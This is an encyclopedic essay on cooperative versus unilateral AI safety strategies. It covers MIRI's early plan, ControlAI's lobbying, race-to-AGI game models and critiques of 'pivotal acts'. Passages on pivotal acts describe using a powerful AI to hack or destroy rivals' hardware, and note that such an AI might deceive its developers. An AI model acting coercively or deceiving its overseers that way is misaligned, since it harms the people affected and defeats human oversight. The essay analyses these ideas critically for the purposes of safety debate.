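# Cooperative AI safety strategies: why plans for safe AI depend on other people's cooperation, and what that requires

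## Safety strategies and the people they depend on

Cooperative AI safety strategies are plans for reducing the gravest risks of artificial intelligence that work only if other people choose to help. The risks include large-scale misuse, the loss of human control over AI systems and, at worst, human extinction. Most people who worry about these risks do not run the companies that build the systems or sit in the legislatures that could restrain those companies. They can do research, give advice, raise money and make arguments, but whether any of this makes AI safer depends on what other people then do.

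The term "cooperative AI safety strategies" comes from Richard Ngo's 2024 essay *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. Ngo ends by advising readers to make contributions that improve the odds of a good outcome if the wider world cooperates, and to give up on guaranteeing one.

### Who the safety actors are, and what they do not decide

A *safety actor* is a person, organisation or government body that acts mainly to reduce severe risks from AI. Examples include a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, a charity that pays for the tests, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which the government set up to examine new models. A *frontier AI company* is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. It is not a safety actor, even if people worried about safety founded it, because its main business is building and selling AI. Some of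 its employees may well be safety actors.

The *AI safety community* is a narrower group, the loose network of researchers, funders and advocates who work on severe AI risk. Many have roots in the rationalist forums, where people debate how to reason well, or in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critical essay, traces the community's ideas to debates among academics and internet users that took shape in those two movements. Many of the field's best-known figures still speak at effective altruism conferences and share donors, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 portrait of the field. But a member of parliament who takes up the cause may be a safety actor without having heard of either movement.

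The people who plan for safe AI don't make most of the decisions that determine how dangerous it becomes. Executives at frontier companies decide what to train and how much to spend on it, and for years they also decided, more or less alone, what to release. In 2024 the law firm Gilbert + Tobin described a British parliamentary committee's concerns about this in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election?* The AI Safety Institute had stressed that it would not hold "responsibility for any release decisions", and the committee feared that the institute would struggle even to see models before release because it couldn't compel companies to share them.

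Governments have since claimed more power over AI companies. In June 2026 Baroness Alexander of Cleveden told the House of Lords that the Trump administration had that week ordered companies to submit new frontier models for review (Hansard, 2026). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that in October the British government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such powers may give a government safety body real leverage, though only over companies its government can reach, and they give researchers and campaigners no direct leverage.

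Safety actors can help write a bill and lobby for it, but only legislators can pass it. In September 2026, for example, American lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Safety actors also do not control the supply of the specialised chips that large models need. A few firms design and manufacture these chips, and governments decide which countries may buy them.

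Safety strategies also depend on the consent of the public, which no single body can give or withhold. Transformer points out that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large corporations, far more than researchers who write technical papers. Many voters already dislike AI, but not necessarily for the reasons that motivate the safety community. In a 2025 poll that the article cites, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI.

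### Unilateral and cooperative strategies

Safety actors have responded to this position in two broad ways. A *unilateral strategy* is a plan designed to succeed whatever other people choose, usually by gaining enough power to decide the outcome. A *cooperative strategy* is a plan that depends on others choosing to do their part and gives them a reason to do it. Without that reason, the planners can only hope that others will help.

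The clearest early case of unilateral thinking comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000 under another name. Until 2006, the group gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" was a technical term for an AI that holds humane values and keeps them as it improves itself. MIRI (2013) announced that it would shift effort that year from public outreach to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It doubted that further outreach would add much, and it thought institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could do that job better because of their universities' prestige.

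Yudkowsky gave a blunter reason that October, in a meeting with the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him saying that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it." He had little hope that an AI project decades later would use safety results handed to it. He said MIRI was gathering people more to do research than to influence others. He added that the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement" and that another project could do it if it took the danger far more seriously than any he could see.

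How firmly MIRI held to this plan is a matter of dispute. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) treats it as the group's actual strategy around 2013. Wei Dai, who had argued against it since 2004, objects among other things that success would have put world-altering power in the hands of a small group that most of the world would not have trusted with it. One reader who had spent years in the company of MIRI's researchers remembered something milder, a mix of technical work, building up a public research field and improving the judgement of key decision-makers. On either account the plan in its pure form shows what "unilateral" means. Rival companies, governments and voters could all have gone on exactly as before, right up to the day the system was running, and the plan would still have worked. (MIRI itself has moved a long way since. By 2026, Transformer reports,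 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares had turned hard towards public outreach.)

ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain, has taken the opposite approach. In December 2024 its staff began approaching British parliamentarians without prior contact. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) describes how they brief each parliamentarian individually on the risk of extinction, then ask them to support binding regulation in public. The group also offers citizens simple tools for contacting politicians and journalists. ControlAI (2026) reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 and had 125 signatories by 5 May.

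The campaign tries to make signing easy. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* acknowledges that specialised AI brings growth and better public services, and it presents binding rules as something the government has already promised. Its supporters come from across the parties and include a former minister for AI, so a hesitant MP can see that they would not be alone in signing.

ControlAI still could not make law itself. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that the group had drafted to ban superintelligence. Such bills usually have little chance without government backing, as MLex noted in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask for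 that backing, and that the government declined. The campaign had won over many people but not the government, whose agreement it needed most, and this is a risk in any cooperative strategy.

A campaign for binding rules is only partly cooperative. Lawmakers and the public are free to refuse it, but the resulting law would compel companies that would otherwise break it. The campaign differs from the MIRI plan in who would do the compelling. A parliament has *legitimacy*, which means that the people affected by its decisions broadly accept its right to make them. A handful of researchers with a powerful machine would not have had that acceptance.

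### Cooperation and its lookalikes

Cooperation here means that people freely do their parts towards a result they all want, accepting some sacrifice or risk. For example, two frontier companies cooperate if each holds back a new model for a month of safety tests, trusting the other to do the same. OpenAI observes in a policy paper that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they can trust others to reciprocate.

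*Coordination* is easier because it only requires people to match their choices. If two companies settle on the same format for reporting accidents, neither has much reason to abandon it or to worry that the other will. The month of testing requires more than matching choices, because a company that waits while its rival launches may lose customers for nothing.

*Deference* means doing what other people want because they want it. A safety researcher defers if they believe a model is dangerous but approve its release because the chief executive is keen. People can cooperate and still argue with each other. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, kept pushing for regulation after the government turned down Sobel's bill. Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake was preparing in November to lead the first debate on the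 subject in the House of Commons chamber and to press ministers for binding rules.

*Coercion* means getting one's way by force or threat. The clearest example in the safety literature is a proposal that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues against in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). Under this proposal, the first team to build a safe and very powerful AI would use it to shut down every other such project in the world, for instance by hacking into competitors' computers, or by destroying their hardware or threatening to. Critch had met at least a dozen people who were serious about this. He proposed instead that a company show its alarming new capabilities to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and let those outsiders help bring in regulation.

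A plan can still be coercive when many institutions carry it out. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch imagines a worldwide network of devices that can disable any hardware running a rogue AI. He calls it a pivotal act if a single institution imposes the network on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each build and install part of it. He thinks the process is both safer and more practical. Yudkowsky replied by asking what would happen to a country that refused to have its computers monitored. He thought the proposal sounded gentle mainly because it was vague. His reply has force against this example, because twenty governments that cooperate with each other can still coerce a twenty-first.

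*Collusion* resembles cooperation most closely, since the people involved may not be able to tell the two apart. For example, two AI companies might find the same dangerous flaw in their products and agree to keep quiet about it. Each does its part and trusts the other, and both benefit, but their customers bear the risk without having had a say.

### The argument in premises

The case for cooperative strategies can now be put in four premises:

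1. How AI turns out depends on the choices of many actors, including companies, governments, chip makers and the public.
2. No safety actor can compel all of them.
3. Attempts to gain control over them provoke resistance.
4. If other people can block a plan, it is a good plan only to the extent that it does well when they cooperate and makes their cooperation more likely.

Therefore safety actors should generally prefer cooperative strategies to unilateral ones.

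The argument depends on the premise about resistance more than it may seem to. If safety actors' only problem were a lack of power, the natural remedy would be to gain more, and MIRI's early plan can be read as a very ambitious attempt to do that. The argument needs some reason to think that seeking power tends to make things worse.

The last premise requires that a plan work well if others cooperate and that it give them a reason to cooperate. A plan can meet one requirement without meeting the other. A safety technique might work very well if every company adopted it, but give them no reason to adopt it because it would cost each of them half its revenue. An international summit might persuade every government to sign a statement, but achieve nothing because the statement commits them to nothing.

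The conclusion is also consistent with safety actors seeking influence, as ControlAI plainly does, and it leaves open whether other people will cooperate.

People dispute each of the premises. A single company with a large enough lead might matter more than everyone else put together, and safety actors might come to control such a company, or a government. Some bids for control may meet little resistance, or resistance that is worth putting up with. The sharpest disagreement is over whether others can be persuaded in time. A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* called this the biggest crux between Critch and his opponents. According to the reader, people who favour drastic action by one team mostly share Critch's view of its dangers, but are much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions of anything. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote. Someone who replied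 to Wei Dai similarly understood the case for MIRI's old strategy to be that it was a very bad plan, but every alternative was worse. If that was the case for it, critics have to show that the cooperative alternative is better, not just list the plan's faults.

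## Why no single actor can make AI safe alone

Leaving each developer to make its own AI systems safe might be enough if the developer got most of the benefit of its care, but with the gravest risks the benefit goes mostly to other people. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the researcher David Krueger describes the risk of extinction as an *externality*, a harm that falls on people outside the decision. Safety from extinction is a common good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed to it. Krueger gives the example of a company that could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Across eight billion people, that chance comes to 8,000 expected deaths. The company would keep the whole billion, while its owners and staff would bear almost none of the expected loss.

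The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that competition makes it even harder to be careful. The first two premises of the case for cooperation, that many actors shape the outcome and that no safety actor can compel them all, are therefore partly claims about competition.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of such a race that later theorists still use as a starting point. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level then affects the outcome. If the winner chose a safety level of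 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on *enmity*. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the truth in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that trims its precautions slightly is slightly more likely to win, but its victory would also be slightly more dangerous. The teams settle where these two effects balance, at a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that no team could do better by changing its choice alone. The safety level at that point is

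safety = µ ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here µ is the maximum capability, and it measures how far skill outweighs recklessness. A team gains one point by dropping every precaution. One point decides a great many races if capabilities run from 0 to 1, and very few if they run from 0 to 20.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, worked out from the model's formulas.

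| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises it, which is more surprising. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks with safety. If all the capabilities are public, the leader can see exactly how close the second team is, and it cuts precautions to stay in front. However, extra teams can make the race safer when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take those risks and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

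In this race, most of the benefit of one team's caution comes from how the other team responds. Armstrong and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their rules. Take two teams at enmity 1 that don't know their own or each other's capability, each with a safety level of one half. Suppose one switches to total safety. If its rival carries on as before, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 44%. If the rival sees the switch and believes it, the rival no longer has to give up as much safety to win. Its own best safety level rises to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster drops to about 12%.

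### When trust is enough

A smaller example shows when a company can expect that kind of response. Two companies are each about to release a new model, and each can be careful or rush. The table shows one company's payoffs in made-up units, and the other's work the same way.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 10 | 2 |
| **Rush** | 8 | 4 |

Let p be the probability that the rival will be careful. Being careful is then worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, on average. Rushing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Both are worth 6 when p is one half, and being careful is worth more when p is higher. So a company that thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be careful has no selfish reason to rush.

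Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. It has two stable outcomes, one where both companies are careful and get 10, and one where both rush and get 4. Two companies can get stuck in the worse outcome, though both prefer the better one, because each expects the other to rush.

If the 8 rises to 12, perhaps because the first company to release will capture most of the market, rushing is worth 12p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 8p. That is 2 units more than the 2 + 8p from being careful, whatever p is. Even a company certain its rival will be careful would rush, since 12 is more than 10. Both companies reason this way and end up with 4 each. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and trust alone cannot solve it, so someone has to change the payoffs.

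### Five ways to make care pay

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a table of the same form, with letters instead of numbers, to identify five factors that favour cooperation between AI companies. Each factor corresponds to one number in the example with the original 8. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

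| Factor | Number in the example | A change that helps | Care now pays if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust: confidence that the rival will be careful | p | 40% to 60% | 50%, as before |
| Shared upside: the value of both being careful | 10 | 10 to 14 | 25% |
| Low exposure: a smaller loss from being careful alone | 2 | 2 to 3 | 33% |
| Low advantage: a smaller gain from rushing alone | 8 | 8 to 6 | 33% |
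| Shared downside: a worse result if both rush | 4 | 4 to 3 | 33% |

The change in the last row makes the world worse in one respect, but a company that expects a ruinous outcome if both rush has more reason to try being careful.

In the version with 12, small changes like these may achieve nothing, because the reward for rushing alone has to fall below the reward for shared care. A law could do this. If every company that rushes must pay a fine of 5, the reward for rushing alone falls from 12 to 7 and the reward when both rush falls from 4 to −1, so care is the better choice whatever the rival does. Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and customers' demands explain why drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't lower their safety standards to compete. AI companies faced much weaker pressures of this kind in 2019.

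Trust also depends on the payoffs and on how much trust already exists. When a company visibly relies on a rival, the rival has grounds to rely on it in return, while a betrayal breeds distrust on both sides. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward care and punish rushing, so a single-round example is probably too pessimistic. But very fast progress in AI could prevent this, because one release might settle the race before anyone could respond.

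The analysis assumes that being first is a large advantage, though Askell and colleagues grant that it may not be. In many industries, companies that enter late do better because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that companies can fail to cooperate without deciding to, for instance by not foreseeing the effects of a small safety budget. Rivals may find it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

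### Races that may not reward speed

People who argue for racing to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can) usually assume that the payoffs resemble those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view and then disputes it. One of its objections is that an actor who races makes its opponents more likely to race, so the actor cannot treat their speed as fixed.

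Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) questions the payoffs by comparing three small games. In the first, an ordinary arms race, a weapon costs 1 unit to build, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is always the better choice. In the second, everyone loses everything if anyone builds. A side that builds pays for the weapon and still loses everything, so neither side has a reason to build, even if the other is building.

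In the remaining game, which falls between these two, there is a 50% chance of doom if either player builds, and the winner takes the usual spoils if the players survive. If the rival abstains, building yields −1 on average and abstaining yields 0. If the rival builds, building yields −6 and abstaining −10. Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this an assurance game. With Grace's stakes, it remains an assurance game for any chance of doom between 45% and 90%, and becomes a prisoner's dilemma below 45%. Grace stresses that she invented the stakes and means only to show that nobody should take the arms race for granted.

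Grace also built a more elaborate model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one scenario, a player's best choice is to work only on safety and lose the race, even though several assumptions favor racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival, who puts everything into speed, is somewhat more likely to use a victory badly. The player would win half the time by ignoring safety and never by working only on safety. Safety work is still the better choice because half of it also protects the rival's system, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is worth more to the player than an unsafe victory of their own.

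This result depends heavily on the rival using the safety work. A more secretive or contemptuous rival might ignore it, which would remove the reason to lose on purpose. Grace calls the models flawed and claims only that, over a plausible range of assumptions, it is far from obvious whether a player should go faster or slower.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, gives a formula for how dangerous AI must be before a race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Let W be the gain from winning with an AI that works as intended, D the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q the chance of that escape when one side builds while its rival pauses. The side that builds has an expected gain of (1 − q)W − qD. Both sides gain zero if they pause together, so building alone is worse than a joint pause whenever q is greater than W ÷ (W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as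 winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

The formula doesn't include how much a side would suffer by losing the race. Fear of losing gives a side reason to build if it expects the other to build, but not if the other has really paused. Each side therefore needs a way to check that the other has paused.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. That figure would be about right if winning were as good as doom is bad, and some people may see it that way. One reader of the essay pointed out that an ageing decision-maker might expect superintelligence to bring a vastly longer life, so W, the value of winning, could be enormous for that person. Two people who agree on the chance of disaster can therefore disagree about which game they are in.

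### What rivals can see of each other

Some of the latest models support the idea that great danger encourages restraint. According to Tan's summary, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) found that the race becomes a coordination game once the expected harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose every player would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, which has a 20% chance of following deployment, whoever deploys. A player who expects the rival to deploy anyway faces an average loss of 200 units whether it waits or not, so its choice depends only on the prize. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change that choice. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race,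 because the winner would still take everything. He proposes holding developers liable for the damage in advance and making the winner share the prize.

The cancellation depends on treating the rival's progress as given, as Tan acknowledges. The model describes a race already under way, in which the other side speeds up by default. If one side's pause could lead the other to pause, waiting would lower the risk and the 200 units would no longer cancel. The two models differ more on whether anyone can still influence the rival than on the danger.

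In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine when a firm does have that chance. They begin with remarks by two heads of frontier AI companies at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce the agreement. If both meant it, they were describing an assurance game.

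In the model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop permanently. At high levels of risk, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If a firm can see immediately that its rival has stopped, the race ends by a definite point, because either firm can stop knowing that the other will want to stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the one that stops first may fall far behind before the other responds, and both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

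Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is of a reckless type that never stops. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. When trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can lead each firm to let the other stop first, because each loses little by waiting for confirmation.

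*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and restart AI development. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. If the danger is mild, the only expected outcome is a race. If it is moderate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. If it is severe, they keep pace, and selfish firms restrain each other without a government. Faster safety research makes this restraint easier to sustain, but in one version of the model, a race remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly could.

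The models concern different kinds of knowledge, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the earlier one that knowledge is dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to rivals, so knowing that a rival is close only adds pressure. In the 2026 models, firms watch what their rivals do and adjust. A firm that hides its most advanced systems can build a lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more attractive. It may well be safer if rivals don't know how close the race is but learn at once when somebody breaks an agreement. In practice, it could be hard to reveal violations without also revealing how close the race is.

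The earlier finding about the number of firms has held up better. According to the survey of earlier work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed in 2026 that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

Severe danger may not restrain real developers as it restrains the firms in these models. In the models, both firms know how large the danger is at each stage. Real developers disagree about that, and the most optimistic one may keep going when the others would stop. People may also respond to danger differently from the modelled firms. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a repeated contest in which players could take risks to move faster. Their unsafe choices varied with their position in the race, not with the level of risk or their own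 attitude to risk. Each player's risks fell on that player alone, so the experiment didn't directly test how people behave when everyone would share the catastrophe. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a developer who has fallen behind will slow down because the danger has grown.

### Safety research in other people's hands

Most safety researchers contribute a technique, a test or a finding rather than running a competitor in any of these races. Andrew Critch has argued that whether such work makes the world safer depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A method that makes an AI follow its user's intentions also works for a user who wants help building something dangerous. Companies also quickly use such methods in their products and their own programmers' tools, which can shorten the time until much more powerful AI arrives. Critch concludes that technical researchers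 need to understand the people and institutions that will apply their results.

Krueger describes a similar problem as a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy an AI that ignores its instructions. As its behaviour improves, it becomes useful, and the incentive to deploy it grows huge while it is still untrustworthy. Partial success at alignment can then increase the number of risky systems in use.

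Some researchers find this too strong. They claim only that safety work helps on average, and they can choose where to work and what to publish. If the main danger is that AI will escape everyone's control, a method of keeping control is valuable even if some people misuse it. This is a fair reply to anyone who would give up technical research, but Critch does not propose that. Safety researchers also still depend on others, because a method of control protects nobody until developers adopt it. In Grace's scenario, likewise, safety research was worth losing a race for because half of it reached the rival.

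### One developer far in front

The strongest objection to this argument is that a developer with a large enough lead would not need anyone's cooperation. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports it. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. At enmity 1, a leader one point ahead can take every precaution. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the leader has a lead that large in 25% of races between two teams and about 3% of races among five. So one developer can sometimes build its AI safely without help, but rarely when many teams are competing.

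The model ends when the first AI is built, but the danger might continue, because others could build an unsafe AI a year later. This makes a *pivotal act* appealing, in which the winner uses its AI to shut down every other project. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch accepts most of the reasoning for such an act. He agrees that very powerful AI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe version eventually. But he wants to say that "the world" allows them to carry on, rather than the leading team, as in the usual argument. If the world can allow this, it can also forbid it, so the leading team need not stop the other projects alone.

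One reader suggested a gentler option, in which the leader's safe AI might protect people by producing vaccines, deterring attackers or helping rivals reach agreements. But the same reader noted that a project that spends time on safety may lose its lead to less cautious ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects gentle measures for a different reason. In a passage that Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that stopping all other developers takes a great deal of power, so weakness cannot be what makes such an AI safe. His example of an act on the necessary scale was to burn all the GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run.

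Critch agrees that a pivotal act would take this, and sees it as a reason for no single team to attempt one. The team would be relying on its AI to carry out an enormous attack correctly, even though the AI might be deceiving them. The plan would also do damage long before the attack, because a company that adopts it has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and those people may come to distrust one another as well. Once they had the power to act, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Critch does think humanity should have ways to disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones preparing to use them.

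The race model also suggests that a plan to end the race safely by destroying rivals' work could make the race more dangerous. A team that expects the winner to destroy its work has much more to lose from a rival's success, so enmity rises and the leader takes fewer precautions at any given lead. This effect depends on rivals learning of the plan, which they probably would, because staff move between companies.

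Defenders of pivotal acts can accept all of this, because their case rests on pessimism about persuading institutions. One reader of Critch's essay noted that these defenders have in mind a world where hardly any other organisation takes the danger seriously. In that world, telling a worried developer that the job belongs to the United Nations would not help.

That description was reasonable in 2022 but fits 2026 less well. In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Voicing support had not yet slowed any of them down. But anyone who still favours acting alone can no longer argue that nobody else is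 worried, and has to argue instead that worried people will fail to act together.

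## Why seeking control provokes resistance

The third premise of the case for cooperation is that attempts to gain control provoke resistance. People who all worry about AI may still fail to act together if each suspects the others of wanting to take charge. Richard Ngo argued for this premise in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (16 July 2024), claiming that the AI safety community tends to accumulate power, that the world defends itself against groups that do so, and that struggles for control of AI will become fiercer. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, but he wrote in a personal capacity and the company did not review the essay. He made this clear only after readers complained that he had not mentioned his employer.

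### What counts as seeking power

Ngo calls the AI safety community *structurally power-seeking*, meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. For example, a charity that raises a hundred million dollars becomes more powerful whether the money is meant to prevent a catastrophe or to promote its director.

His examples are mostly ordinary activities. Safety groups raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to shape the values that AI systems will have. They favour people who already worry about AI when they hand out jobs and grants, and they recruit university and even high-school students. They also try to keep some research and some model weights private. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.)

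Ngo claims that the AI safety community seeks power more than most other advocacy groups do, though he doesn't think this is necessarily wrong, since nobody gets much done without some power. He thinks this is partly because of how its members reason. People who work backwards from the result they want soon notice that power would help, while people who judge actions by rules or character are more likely to find the pursuit of power distasteful. Members also feel unusually responsible and short of time. Many expect the rest of the world to act too late, and conclude that somebody needs a central plan. The community also focuses on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young, because its subject is abstract, and because of who happened to start it.

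One reader replied that the comparison rested on impressions. Environmentalists had spent more than $30 million on lobbying in 2023 and had political parties in 90 countries, while a hostile news article had put AI safety lobbying at about $2 million. Ngo answered that he had said "most" groups, not all, and that AI safety was set apart by its rapid growth and the other features he had listed. Neither had a good way to measure how much a movement seeks power, so the comparison remains unproven. But the argument hardly depends on the comparison, because a movement can alarm people without being the most power-hungry.

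Another reader thought the term "power-seeking" made innocent behaviour sound sinister, since someone who goes to a networking event hoping for a job in housing policy is also trying to gain influence. Ngo compared this to the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. Going to one networking event isn't power-seeking, but it becomes so when someone takes every opportunity to pitch themselves to the most powerful people in the room.

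### Why good intentions don't reassure people

According to Ngo, people are very wary of apparent attempts to gain power, and the AI safety community has already met several kinds of backlash. Critics attacked decisions not to release models publicly and the movement's reliance on billionaire donors. Journalists portrayed AI safety as something like a conspiracy. AI ethics researchers asked whose values AI systems would follow. An *accelerationist* movement (often written "e/acc"), which wants technology to advance as fast as possible, grew up around defending open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify.

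Good intentions do little to prevent resistance, because outsiders can't see them. A sincere group and a self-interested one may ask for the same powers and give the same reasons. So people often set aside the stated reasons and ask who would gain power. Ngo considers this habit useful because people often decide to seek power first and justify it afterward.

Refusing a group new power can make sense even for an observer who thinks the group is probably sincere. Suppose the observer is 90% sure of its sincerity, and that a sincere group would do 1 unit of good with the power while an insincere one would do 20 units of harm. On average, granting the power is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the observer should refuse. Further assurances of sincerity won't help if an insincere group would give them too, but a limit on the power might. If a court could overrule the group and so hold the possible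 harm to 5 units, granting the power would be worth +0.4.

The same sum shows why safety actors find the resistance so frustrating. Someone who expects AI to cause a disaster may think a sincere group would do 10 units of good, not 1, which makes granting the power without limit worth +7. The two observers trust the group equally and disagree only about how much danger it would avert.

A commenter suspected that people object to something narrower than power, such as disempowering others or breaking the rules to get ahead. The commenter's counterexample was the Gates Foundation, which has a great deal of money, influences the development of technology and sometimes lobbies governments. Ngo agreed that a group with a narrow and widely accepted purpose meets less opposition, and that he should explain in more detail what provokes it. But he pointed out that Bill Gates had become a favourite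 subject of conspiracy theories because of the foundation, even though it mostly avoids wider political disputes.

If the commenter is right, safety actors could keep gathering power as long as they did it politely. Ngo thinks individuals can often manage this but movements mostly can't. A movement that wants to be good at politics has to recruit politically skilled people, and he expects them to weaken its culture of honest inquiry.

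He doesn't recommend avoiding backlash in every case, because bad publicity often matters less than people fear, and avoiding it can do more harm than the publicity would. But damage to a group's reputation accumulates, and it encourages an "us versus them" mentality in which both sides find it harder to think clearly.

### Why the struggles will become harder to win

Ngo also claims that strategies that require power will become riskier. People who took AI seriously early could invest money, time and reputation in ways that would bring them far more power if AI became as important as they expected. They also had few rivals, because most people did not see control over AI as power worth fighting for. Ngo expected that as AI improved, more people would compete for that control, including some who are extremely good at winning power struggles. A group of researchers is less likely to outmanoeuvre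 a government, for example, once it has decided that AI is a matter of national survival.

In a comment on the essay, Will Aldred proposed that safety actors should get better at winning. He admitted that this would be uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to some degree. Ngo's argument does not entirely rule this out, but safety actors would be competing with people who have practised politics all their lives, and every visible improvement by the safety actors would give observers another reason to worry about them.

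### The trouble with trying to ensure a good outcome

Ngo later added a passage to the essay that he thought might be its most important practical lesson. Many people in AI safety feel it is their job to "ensure" that things go well, or to find a plan that is "sufficient". He thinks this aim biases them towards controlling other people. Anyone who needs a guarantee will see every person with a free choice as a weakness in the plan, because that person might choose badly. When the planner tries to remove the weakness by gaining control, other people resist, which makes the future look even less safe and leads the planner to want still more control.

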